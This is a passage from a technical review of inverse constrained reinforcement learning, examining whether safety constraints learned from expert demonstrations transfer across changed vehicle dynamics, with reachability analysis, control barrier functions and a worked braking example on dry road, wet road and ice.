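# Do learned constraints stay valid when environment dynamics change?

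## Learned constraints, learned rewards and the claim that constraints transfer better

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Somebody has to supply that reward, and usually also a list of things the agent must not do. Both are hard to write down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot. Anyone who asks it for toast assumes it won't break the plates, and so easily forgets to specify that. One remedy is to record a competent person or machine doing the task, and to infer from the behaviour what this expert was pursuing, which is a reward, or avoiding, which is a constraint.

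People who learn a constraint usually hope to reuse it where the same action has a different effect, such as on a heavier vehicle or a wetter road. Researchers often argue that constraints transfer to such settings better than rewards do. This argument is intuitive and some experiments support it, but its weakness is that the constraint is learned from an expert who was avoiding danger with a particular body in a particular environment.

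### Markov decision processes, costs and budgets

Nearly all of this work uses a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a time horizon $T$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. It also has the two parts that matter most here, the dynamics and the reward function. The environment's dynamics are the transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. For example, a car that brakes hard will be moving faster one second later on ice than on dry tarmac because the dynamics differ, but the reward for arriving on time can be the same on both.

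A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value under any function $f$ of states and actions is the expected discounted total of $f$ over the trajectories it produces:

$$J(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, p}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The expectation depends on both $p$ and $\pi$, so a fixed policy can gain or lose value when the dynamics change, even if $f$ stays the same.

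A constrained MDP adds a cost function $c(s, a)$ and a budget $\epsilon$. The agent now has to solve

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \leq \epsilon.$$

A constraint is hard if costs are never negative and the budget is zero, because the policy must then never enter a costly state. A positive budget makes it soft. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a soft constraint permits even very costly states if the chance of reaching them is small enough. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) set out to learn hard constraints in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, but their neural network gives every state a cost above zero. A budget of exactly zero would rule out every policy, so they train with a very small positive one, which strictly speaking makes the constraint soft.

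Solvers commonly turn the constraint into a penalty. They train the policy on $r - \lambda c$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the constraint's limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. The multiplier is not part of the constraint, and the solver searches for it again in each new environment.

### Inferring a reward and inferring a constraint

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations by an expert policy $\pi_E$ and searches for a reward that would make this behaviour the best available. Without the regularising terms that Liu and colleagues include, the problem is

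$$\max_{r} \min_{\pi} \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r).$$

The inner step trains the policy that does best under a candidate reward. The outer step picks the reward that most favours the expert over that policy. The search can end once no candidate reward separates the expert from the policy.

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which some authors call inverse constraint learning, narrows the problem by usually treating the reward as known. That a driver wants to arrive soon is easy to write down, and what needs explaining is the detours. Kim and colleagues put the problem this way:

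$$\min_{\pi} \; J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{c} \; J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c) \leq 0$$

The learner searches for the highest-reward policy whose cost is no higher than the expert's under any candidate cost function. Adding a multiplier $\lambda$ turns this into optimizing $J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c)$ over $c$, $\lambda$ and $\pi$, which is the IRL objective with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. So a reward correction, meaning a penalty added to the known reward, can often explain the same demonstrations as an explicit constraint. The two may behave differently only when someone uses them in another environment.

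Most ICRL algorithms run a loop:

1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the current constraint, which at the start typically forbids nothing.
2. Compare the states and actions in that policy's trajectories with those in the demonstrations.
3. Forbid, or make more costly, what the policy does and the expert does not.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the expert.

In an illustrative cartoon by Anwar and colleagues, two bridges lead to a goal, and a lion sits on the lower, quicker one. The simulator contains no lion, so the learner's first policy takes the lower bridge, while the expert takes the upper one. The learner infers from this difference that the lower bridge is off limits, but it doesn't learn the reason.

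Scobee and Sastry made the comparison probabilistic by assuming that an expert picks each possible trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The best constraint is the one that rules out trajectories with the greatest total probability without ruling out any that were demonstrated. Suppose the lower bridge earns a reward of 2 and the upper bridge 1. An unconstrained expert would take the upper bridge about 27% of the time, and ten such crossings in a row would have a probability of about two in a million. A constraint that closes the lower bridge would raise that probability to 1.

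Knowing the reward reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do also fits the demonstrations, even though some of that behaviour may be safe. Kim and colleagues warn that learning from a single task tends towards such a constraint. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted the possible unsafe sets in a grid of 25 cells, each safe or unsafe. There are about 33.5 million, and four safe demonstrations left 256. The researchers then listed every path with a higher reward that the expert could have taken but did not, and required each one to contain an unsafe cell. That left three sets, and no further demonstration of the kind they considered could distinguish between them.

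Kim and colleagues regard recovering the true constraint as the wrong goal for realistic problems. They prove instead that some constraint found by the loop yields a policy that earns at least the expert's reward and exceeds the expert's true cost by no more than an error term, which shrinks towards zero as the loop continues. This guarantee is useful in the source environment, where the expert gave the demonstrations, but it does not extend to a target environment with different dynamics. Two learned constraints can both satisfy it and still disagree about states that are rare under the source dynamics but may be common in the target environment.

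### Why constraints might carry over

Anwar and colleagues give the usual reason for expecting constraints to transfer well. Constraints are often part of the environment and apply to every agent in it, as a speed limit applies to all vehicles. Rewards depend on the task, which differs between a taxi and a delivery van. It therefore makes sense to learn a constraint from one agent and reuse it for others with different goals or bodies, and Anwar and colleagues did this successfully with simulated robots. Chou and colleagues give the similar example of a road accident, which a car must avoid whatever its destination.

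Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, argue for inferring the constraints and then learning safe policies, because a policy copied from an expert comes with no guarantee for an agent with different transition dynamics. Liu and colleagues make the strongest claim, with a worked example in which a learned constraint keeps a state off limits whatever the dynamics and the reward, while the effect of a learned penalty depends on both.

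The reasoning is sound for speed limits, but ICRL also finds other kinds of constraint. Scobee and Sastry describe a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A specific car on a specific road stays below 100 km/h because of the law, and below 4 m/s² because of the limits of its engine. Their definition counts both as constraints, and a demonstration will violate neither. The speed limit would still apply to a different car on that road, but the acceleration limit depends on the engine, and behaviour alone does not reveal which kind of constraint has been learned.

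A learned constraint may fail to transfer even when the danger belongs entirely to the environment. If a van needs forty metres to stop from a given speed, a careful driver never comes within forty metres of a wall at that speed, and a learner that sees only the driving may well mark the whole strip as forbidden. The width of that strip depends on the van and the road surface. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that ICRL tends to recover this larger region, the states from which failure is inevitable under the expert's dynamics. They describe reuse under different dynamics as a hope that naive transfer is unlikely to fulfil.

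Learned rewards are also meant to transfer. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of IRL as recovering rewards that transfer across environments with differing dynamics. They note that earlier work showed this is possible when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. So a fair comparison has to learn the reward and the constraint from demonstrations with the same variety of dynamics.

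Some papers also use wording that suggests broader results than they show. Chou and colleagues write that their method "generalizes across system dynamics". They mean that it works on several kinds of system, from a simple moving point to a car-like vehicle. They learned a new constraint for each system and did not transfer any constraint from one system to another.

### What it means for a constraint to stay valid

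One could call a learned constraint valid if a new policy trained with it in the target environment never violates the true constraint, the one the expert respected. This sense of validity matters most when violations injure people. However, a useless constraint can easily satisfy it, since forbidding nearly everything will produce very few violations.

Validity can also mean that the constraint does not restrict the agent needlessly. A constraint is over-conservative when it forbids states or actions that are safe in the target environment, which causes the agent to lose reward. In the transfer test by Anwar and colleagues, agents under constraints from two baseline methods committed no violations but earned less than an agent trained without a constraint.

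Finally, the task may no longer be possible under the constraint. Qadri and colleagues assume that some policy in the target environment can obey the transferred constraint, and note that the training problem otherwise has no solution. It is probably more common for the agent to obey the constraint but never reach its goal. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) reports failures of one earlier ICRL method in new environments. The robot trained with that method failed to reach the goal when carrying a tray, and it violated the constraints in wall-following and wiping tasks more often than the robot trained with the newer method.

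We can therefore conclude little from a violation rate alone. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports the reward from violation-free trajectories, which reveals when an agent stays safe by achieving nothing. The study of trays and wiping reports the share of goals reached alongside the violation rate. Either pair of measures is informative, but low reward alone does not show whether the task has become impossible or the constraint has only made it slower.

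### Noise, control, bodies and goals

"A new environment" can mean several things, and a constraint that survives one change may fail under another.

| Change | What differs from the source environment | How it can affect a learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier transitions | The same action has more scattered results, as in gusting wind | A margin that was wide enough becomes too thin, and a hard constraint may be impossible to keep with certainty |
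| Weaker or stronger control | The agent turns, brakes or accelerates less or more sharply | States that were already hopeless for the expert become recoverable, or the reverse |
| A different body | The states and actions themselves change, for instance from four legs to wheels | The constraint can depend only on quantities that both bodies share, such as position |
| A different reward | The agent has a new goal while the dynamics stay the same | The agent heads for states that the expert had no reason to visit, where the constraint is a guess |

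Researchers often use evidence about one row to support claims about another. Kim and colleagues learn constraints meant for new tasks, but they assume the same dynamics throughout, so their results apply only to the last row. Liu and colleagues also change only the reward in their worked example, although the conclusion they draw from it mentions dynamics too. Anwar and colleagues moved a constraint from a four-legged robot to a simple point robot with its own reward function, so both the body and the goal changed. For this transfer, they had to relearn the constraint from position coordinates alone, because the rest of the first robot's 113-dimensional state had no counterpart in the second.

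Qadri and colleagues use vehicles that share the same state space and equations of motion and differ only in control authority, meaning how strongly and quickly each can change its own motion.

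## Establish which states the learner has marked as forbidden

The forbidden region that a learner infers may be either the failure set or the inevitable-failure set. The failure set contains the states where the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The inevitable-failure set also contains the states where the car has not reached the tree but can no longer avoid it. The failure set depends only on where the tree stands, but the inevitable-failure set also depends on the brakes, the steering and the ground, so it can change when the dynamics change. Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal ICRL learner recovers the inevitable-failure set of the vehicle used in the demonstrations.

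### Failure that has happened and failure that is certain

Control engineers have long distinguished between the two sets. Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that checking distances is not enough to keep a robot safe, because a robot some way from an obstacle can still be moving too fast, or pointing too far in the wrong direction, to avoid it.

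To make this precise, let $h(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside the obstacle. The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states where $h$ is negative. Now let a controller choose actions that keep the vehicle away from the obstacle, while an opponent chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind, that push the vehicle towards it. If both do as well as they can, the closest approach along the resulting path $\xi$ is

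$$V(s) = \max_{\text{control}} \; \min_{\text{disturbance}} \; \min_{t \geq 0} \; h(\xi(t)).$$

The inevitable-failure set $\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{F})$ contains the states where $V$ is negative. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes $V$ from $h$ by working backwards in time. The path from a state includes that state, so $V$ never exceeds $h$, and the inevitable-failure set always contains the failure set.

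### Why safe demonstrations fit both sets

Suppose two experts drive the same car with the same goal. One only has to avoid touching trees. The other follows a stricter rule and must avoid every state from which touching a tree is certain. Qadri and colleagues show that both experts have exactly the same best policies (Lemma 4.1).

A policy that never enters the failure set never enters the inevitable-failure set either, because every policy that passes through the inevitable-failure set ends in failure. Conversely, a policy that avoids the inevitable-failure set also avoids the failure set inside it. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, so the same policy is best under both. Recording more safe driving in the same car doesn't help distinguish the rules, since experts following either one would produce the same recordings.

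The argument relies on two conditions that real recordings may not meet. First, the episode must last long enough for the failure to happen. If a recording stops as a car crosses a finishing line at full speed, with a wall just beyond, it includes states from which the car could no longer avoid crashing. Second, the disturbance must be as bad as the definition assumes. A pilot in ordinary wind may fly safely through states that a worst-case gust would have made fatal. In both cases, a learner would count these states as safe and infer a smaller forbidden region than the one in the lemma.

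### What an ideal learner recovers

The lemma leaves open which of the two sets a learner will report. Qadri and colleagues answer this in their Theorem 4.2 by following one round of an idealised ICRL loop:

1. The expert maximises reward plus entropy, which is a bonus for acting randomly, while never entering the failure set. The bonus gives every permitted path some probability.
2. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy with the same bonus. This policy visits every state with some probability, including states inside the obstacle.
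3. The learner fits a classifier that separates the states its own policy visits from the states the expert visits.
4. The learner uses the classifier's output as the new cost.

If $\rho_0(s)$ is how often the learner's policy visits a state and $\rho_E(s)$ is how often the expert does, the best possible classifier is

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert gets a cost of about 0.7, and a state it visits 200 times as often gets about 5.3. The cost is infinite only in states the expert never visits. By the lemma, the expert never enters the inevitable-failure set, and the entropy bonus makes it visit every other state. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the inevitable-failure set.

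The theorem assumes an exact solver, a cost function that can take any shape, and an expert who visits every safe state. The last assumption matters most in practice, since real experts skip many safe states that are out of their way. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations of many tasks relax this requirement, because different goals take the expert through different parts of the state space.

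In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (October 2025), Yang and Sibai trained a constraint from 150 trajectories of a simple robot passing a round obstacle. The constraint correctly covered the obstacle, but also open space further out, where the expert had rarely been. So a learned constraint usually forbids both states where failure is inevitable and states where data is missing. The missing data would be a problem in a new environment even if the dynamics stayed the same.

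Qadri and colleagues compare their result to the difference between a reward and a value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state. A value function already accounts for the dynamics, which makes it easier to find a good policy but harder to transfer the function to another system. Similarly, knowing the inevitable-failure set saves a learner from trying hopeless states in the source environment, and ICRL can estimate this set without anyone specifying the failure set. The drawback arises only when the inevitable-failure set is transferred to another system.

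### A test with a strong and a weak car

To see whether an imperfect learner behaves like the ideal one, Qadri and colleagues simulated a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle with a position and a heading, and a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car moved forward at a nominal speed of 0.6. One control added to or subtracted from this speed, and the other set the turning rate. Both controls ranged from −1.5 to 1.5 in the agile version and from −0.7 to 0.7 in the non-agile version. In both versions, a disturbance of up to 0.6 could push the car along each axis.

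The two cars have different inevitable-failure sets because of these numbers. When the agile car is heading straight at the obstacle along one axis, it can back away at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forward. The non-agile car can back away at only 0.1, so the disturbance carries it towards the obstacle at 0.5, and the car has to turn away in time.

The researchers first computed each car's true inevitable-failure set on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid. They then trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was, and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. An ICRL algorithm by Kim and colleagues learned one constraint for each car. The algorithm's neural network could only output values between −1 and 1, not infinite costs, so the researchers counted states with an output above 0.6 as forbidden.

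In Qadri and colleagues' images, the learned region for the non-agile car extends beyond the obstacle, much as the computed set does. The region for the agile car stays close to the obstacle. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, because each extra task requires training another full policy.

This is good evidence that the effect occurs outside the idealised theorem, but it is mostly visual. The researchers also plot accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over three random seeds. According to the caption, however, these scores compare the learned region with the true failure set, not with the inevitable-failure set. A high score would then mean that the learned region resembles the obstacle, as expected for the agile car but not for the other. The researchers also tested only one simple system, and they did not train a policy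 for one car with the other car's constraint.

Qadri and colleagues suggest that others missed the effect because they often test ICRL on agile systems. A robot that can stop or turn almost instantly has hardly any states from which failure is certain but has not yet happened, so its two sets nearly coincide. The simple robot in Yang and Sibai's experiment controls its velocity directly, so it can stop instantly anywhere and its two sets are identical. Recovering an obstacle's outline from such a robot is therefore little evidence of what a learner would recover from a loaded lorry.

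### Three directions of transfer

Qadri and colleagues then ask what happens when a constraint learned from one vehicle is used to train a policy for another. Their vehicles have low, moderate or very high agility. The most agile vehicle can always avoid the failure set, so its inevitable-failure set is the failure set itself. The moderate vehicle's inevitable-failure set contains that set, and the least agile vehicle's contains both. The researchers infer the effects of transfer from this nesting and do not test them experimentally.

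A constraint learned from the most agile vehicle transfers to a less agile one because the learned constraint is the failure set. By the lemma, a policy that is optimal while avoiding the failure set is also optimal while avoiding the less agile vehicle's own inevitable-failure set.

When a constraint learned on a less agile vehicle is applied to a more agile one, it forbids states from which the more agile vehicle could still escape, so the resulting policy is too conservative.

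Qadri and colleagues also call transferring the constraint from the moderate vehicle to the least agile one over-conservative. A policy for the least agile vehicle has to avoid the learned set, so it also has to avoid every state from which entering that set is inevitable. They point out that this enlarged region contains the least agile vehicle's own inevitable-failure set.

That is correct, but the two regions are equal when the sets are nested. By definition, a vehicle outside its own inevitable-failure set can stay outside it forever. The learned set lies within that set, so the vehicle can stay out of the learned set too. Under the paper's assumptions, the transfer therefore forbids no additional states.

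The nesting is a strong assumption, though. A target vehicle with worse brakes but sharper steering is neither more nor less agile than the source. It may be able to swerve out of states from which the source could not avoid failure, but the transferred constraint would still forbid them.

### A worked example: braking on dry road, wet road and ice

The following example is an illustration and comes from none of the papers. A car drives straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second squared. It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) that makes:

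- 25 m on a dry road, with $b = 8$
- 50 m on a wet road, with $b = 4$
- 100 m on ice, with $b = 2$

The failure set is the same on all three surfaces: every state in which the car has hit the wall. The inevitable-failure set contains every state with $d < v^2/(2b)$. Suppose a learner has watched careful drivers on a dry road and inferred the dry rule perfectly. That rule forbids being closer than $v^2/16$ to the wall, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. How useful the rule is on ice depends on how the car uses it.

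Many safety systems use the constraint to check the next state, blocking an action only if it would lead to a forbidden state. At 40 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car satisfies the dry rule, which requires only 25 m. But the car needs 100 m to stop on ice, so it can no longer avoid a crash. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from this point, the car reaches the edge of the forbidden region 20 m from the wall, still moving at 17.9 m/s. From there, no action on ice can satisfy the rule, and the car hits the wall at 15.5 m/s.

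**As something for a planner to avoid.** Now give the same dry rule to a planner that knows how the car brakes on ice and looks ahead until the car has stopped. It accepts a state only if some way of driving keeps the car out of the forbidden region the whole time. If the car brakes fully from distance $d_0$ and speed $v_0$, then $v^2 = v_0^2 - 4(d_0 - d)$, and its margin over the dry rule is

$$d - \frac{v^2}{16} = \frac{3}{4}d + \frac{d_0}{4} - \frac{v_0^2}{16}.$$

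The margin shrinks as the car approaches the wall, so it is smallest when the car stops. By then the car has travelled $v_0^2/4$ metres, and the dry rule only requires that it is not past the wall. The planner therefore requires $d_0 \geq v_0^2/4$, which is 100 m at 20 m/s. This is the correct rule for ice, although the planner was never given it.

A learned rule can also be too strict after the dynamics change. A rule learned on ice keeps the car 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which is four times the distance it needs on a dry road. A planner can't correct this, because looking ahead can only add states to the forbidden region. At 40 m from the wall, the ice rule limits the car to 12.6 m/s, although 25.3 m/s would be safe on the dry road.

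The same calculation gives the results for all six changes of surface at 20 m/s:

| Rule learned on | Used on | Distance needed | Next-state check permits | Planner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | Wet road | 50 m | 25 m (crash) | 50 m |
| Dry road | Ice | 100 m | 25 m (crash) | 100 m |
| Wet road | Ice | 100 m | 50 m (crash) | 100 m |
| Wet road | Dry road | 25 m | 50 m | 50 m |
| Ice | Wet road | 50 m | 100 m | 100 m |
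| Ice | Dry road | 25 m | 100 m | 100 m |

The planner always keeps the longer of the two stopping distances. It is safe in every row but over-conservative whenever the target road has more grip than the source road.

A planner gets this result only if it looks far enough ahead. Stopping from 20 m/s on ice takes ten seconds. A planner using the dry rule accepts a distance of 52 m if it looks two seconds ahead and about 81 m if it looks five seconds ahead, and both lead to a crash. Derajić addresses this problem for robots that constantly replan over a short horizon by requiring each plan to end outside a learned estimate of the inevitable-failure set. Collision avoidance improved most when the horizon was short.

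Training a new policy by reinforcement learning in the target environment is also a kind of planning, because it accounts for violations that an action leads to much later in the episode. It loses this advantage if the discount factor gives those violations too little weight, or if a soft constraint's budget allows them.

An agent can also check more than one step ahead without planning to a standstill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets an agent act only if a backup policy could, with high probability, return it within a set number of steps to a region where it is known to be able to stay safe. That region must be correct for the target dynamics, so one calculated for a dry road would not protect a car on ice.

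### Separating the two sets with known dynamics

Chou and colleagues published a possible answer in 2018, long before Qadri and colleagues described the problem. Their learner is given the dynamics, the control limits and the objective that the expert was minimising. As in their 25-cell grid, it infers that every path that scores better than the expert's on that objective contains an unsafe state, but it considers only paths that the vehicle could have driven. A detour that the car's turning circle made necessary no longer counts as evidence of an obstacle, because the known dynamics already explain it.

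The lemma still applies here. Suppose the goal lies behind a tree and the highest-reward path runs straight through the tree. This path crosses states in front of the tree where a collision is inevitable, and then the tree itself. The learner can infer only that at least one state on the path is forbidden, which either the failure set or the inevitable-failure set would explain.

For each grid cell, the learner assumes that the cell is safe and checks whether any map of safe and unsafe cells still fits the data. It marks the cell as guaranteed unsafe only if no such map fits. The true failure set is always among the maps that fit, so every marked cell lies inside it if the grid and time steps are fine enough. The states in front of the tree are not marked. The marked cells are part of the failure set, and they should stay valid as constraints under any dynamics as long as the obstacle does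 not move.

The guaranteed cells may make up only a small part of the failure set. Chou and colleagues prove that these cells all lie in an outer shell of the set, no thicker than the distance the vehicle can move in one time step. In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary. If a car travels at 20 m/s and the time step is 0.1 s, the shell is at most 2 m thick. A faster target vehicle, checked at the same intervals, could cross the shell between checks.

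They also show that restrictive dynamics shrink the learnable part of the shell, because the vehicle has fewer alternative paths to compare with the demonstration. This is a problem for transfer because the method would be most useful for sluggish vehicles, whose two sets differ most, but less of the shell can be learned for them.

The guarantee weakens further when Chou and colleagues cut continuous trajectories into time steps, which can miss cells. In their test with a Dubins car, the learner wrongly marked some cells outside the obstacle as guaranteed unsafe. The theory then guarantees only that the learned unsafe set lies within a padded version of the obstacle. The padding can be as wide as the farthest the car could travel during the longest sampled trajectory, which lasted 14.1 seconds. The actual errors were much smaller, and additional demonstrations removed them.

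Finally, the method needs to know the cost function the expert was minimising and how far from optimal the demonstrations were. For human drivers in a simulator, the researchers assumed that any path with less than 90% of the demonstrated path's cost was certainly unsafe, and gave higher-cost paths a lower probability of being unsafe. This produced the largest errors in their experiments.

The grid also becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows, which Chou and colleagues call their method's largest shortcoming. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) replaces the grid with a constraint described by a few parameters, and needs only a simulator of the vehicle, not its equations. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) keeps all the constraints that fit the demonstrations and identifies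 which states might be unsafe.

Someone using these methods in a new environment has to decide how to treat the uncertain states. A planner that avoids only the states guaranteed to be unsafe may drive into a part of the obstacle that the demonstrations never revealed. Avoiding every possibly unsafe state is much safer, but some of those states may be forbidden only because of the source vehicle's limits.

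### Recomputing the forbidden set for the target

The practical remedy is to recover the failure set and then use the target's dynamics to calculate a new inevitable-failure set from it. A useful first test is to vary the speed and heading at a fixed position. A wall stays where it is when the car speeds up, so if the learned boundary moves outwards with speed, the constraint includes the source vehicle's braking distance.

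Sometimes a person can recover the failure set by recognising the wall in the middle of the learned region. Otherwise, the designer could collect demonstrations from a vehicle so agile that the learned region nearly matches the failure set, or use a method with known dynamics. Qadri and colleagues also propose intersecting constraints learned under several dynamics, or learning from features that don't depend on the dynamics.

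In the braking example, setting $h = d$ gives the value function $V = d - v^2/(2b)$. The distance to the wall, $d$, carries over to any road, so only the stopping distance, $v^2/(2b)$, needs replacing. Derajić builds neural networks with this structure, which subtract a learned correction that can never be negative from the measured distance to the obstacles. The network therefore can't classify a state inside a detected obstacle as safe, however wrong the correction is. The correction can still be too small, so the guarantee covers the failure set but not the states around it.

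Calculating the correction takes a lot of computation. Qadri and colleagues needed 8 million grid points for a car with three state variables, and a drone with six would need 64 trillion at the same resolution. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, describe the calculation as usually intractable for controlled systems. They avoid it by computing only where one fixed motion policy would lead, and tested this on a robot arm. Their method therefore counts a state as unsafe if that policy fails from it, even if a better policy could stay safe.

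Derajić uses a different method to handle systems with up to 13 state variables. For many vehicles, the best way to escape is always to use the controls at their limits, such as full braking in the example. A computer can therefore search over sequences of these extreme actions from a sample of states, and a neural network learns from the results. The networks are approximations, and Derajić stresses that they do not automatically have the guarantees of the exact calculation.

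Another option is a control barrier function. This is a function $B$ of the state that is positive in a safe region and satisfies the following condition: in every state there is an available action $u$ for which

$$\dot{B}(x, u) + \alpha(B(x)) \geq 0,$$

where $\dot{B}$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The closer the vehicle is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. A safety filter can then replace any unsafe action with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. It considers only the present moment, as the next-state check does, but it works because $B$ already takes the vehicle's limits into account.

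Yang and Sibai learn such functions from demonstrations. They use a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train a neural network to satisfy the inequality and to be positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones. They also trained a second network with the true labels. With a Dubins car, the filter based on learned labels led to collisions in 1.8% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the filter based on true labels. With a simulated quadrotor, the collision rates were 17.1% and 1.5%.

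When the learned constraint was used directly as a check on the next state, the quadrotor collided in 32.1% of runs with a coarse choice of actions and in 24.2% with a finer one. The limited choice of actions explains some of these collisions. But they occurred under the source dynamics, where the inevitable-failure set is the right one to use, so an imperfect learned constraint is risky as a next-state check even before the dynamics change.

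Yang and Sibai did not test changed dynamics. Retraining their barrier function for a new vehicle would require labels from a set recomputed for the target dynamics, as well as the new equations. For example, labels learned on a dry road would mark a car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s as safe, but on ice the inequality could not hold all the way to a stop, so the two parts of the training objective would contradict each other.

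Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, propose a shortcut that carries an existing barrier function to another system and subtracts a safety margin:

$$b_{\text{target}}(x) = b_{\text{source}}(\Pi(x)) - \phi(m(x))$$

Here $\Pi(x)$ is the source state that best matches the target state $x$, $m(x)$ measures how badly the two match, and $\phi$ turns this mismatch into a margin. The researchers designed a barrier function for a simple point mass and used it on a simulated quadrotor, which avoided every obstacle. However, each quadrotor state had a perfectly matching point-mass state, so the test does not show how well the margin works when the match is imperfect.

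The braking car example shows a gap in the method. A car on a dry road can copy every motion that is possible on ice, so the mismatch is zero and the dry rule carries over unchanged, including its 25 m distance. The proof by Bousias and colleagues assumes that the source's inequality holds for every action, but a barrier function only guarantees that at least one action satisfies it. At the edge of the dry rule, that action is braking at 8 m/s², which is impossible on ice. Anyone who transfers a barrier function to a vehicle with weaker control therefore also has to check that the vehicle can perform the required actions.

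If the failure set cannot be recovered, the learned constraint may still be usable unchanged. For this to work, the target vehicle should be no more capable than the source in any respect, and the planner should know the target dynamics and look ahead far enough for the vehicle to stop.

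## Choose between carrying over a constraint and carrying over a reward

The braking example assumed that the car carries a forbidden region over to the new road. It could instead carry over a reward correction, a penalty that often explains the same demonstrations equally well. Few researchers have compared the two in a new environment, and most who did changed the reward along with the dynamics or changed only the reward.

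### From a four-legged robot to two others

Anwar and colleagues ran an early transfer test in 2021. Their four-legged robot, Ant, earns reward for covering distance, and its expert never went more than three units behind the origin. They transferred the learned constraint to a point robot, which earns reward for circling the origin, and to a copy of Ant with two of its legs disabled.

The experiments compared ICRL with two baselines. One was a classifier trained to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. The other, based on the imitation method GAIL, added the logarithm of a classifier's output to the known reward. This second baseline is in effect a reward correction, and it did as well as ICRL on Ant itself.

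The researchers transferred all three learned functions as constraints. Only the ICRL constraint let the new robots earn as much reward as an expert, while the constraints from both baselines were over-conservative. In GAIL's case, this is plausibly because training continues until the classifier can no longer distinguish the learner from the expert, so its output carries little information about which states are forbidden.

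For the point robot, the constraint network took only the position coordinates as input. The true constraint depends on one of them, x, so the designers had removed nearly all irrelevant inputs.

The damaged Ant is the more informative test because it has the same state variables, actions and reward as the healthy one, and differs only in the effect of its actions. The constraint still worked, but this was an easy case. The target robot was less capable than the source and used a newly trained policy, the favourable combination described in the previous section. The constraint's boundary was also a fixed line.

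### A simpler method that works as well in the source environment

ICRL searches for both a cost function $c$ and a multiplier $\lambda$. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued that the separate search for $\lambda$ is unnecessary if the learner can choose any positive multiple of each cost function it considers, because $\lambda c$ is then already one of the available cost functions. The problem reduces to IRL with the known reward fixed, and the learner fits only the penalty. The argument applies to a neural network with unbounded output, but not to a classifier whose output stays between 0 and 1.

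The researchers tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the track. They compared their method with an existing implementation of the ICRL algorithm by Anwar and colleagues. Their simplest version had a lower violation rate on three of four summary statistics, and generally earned more reward before the first violation, though not always by a significant margin. A version with three changes to the training earned significantly more reward on all four statistics. On one robot, they also replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations with unsafe ones, and both methods still ended with almost no violations.

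Hugessen and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the ICRL implementation, so they do not conclude that IRL is always better. Their results show that a reward correction can be a good way to learn what an expert avoids, but they ran all of their tests in the source environment.

### Two routes and a penalty that is too small

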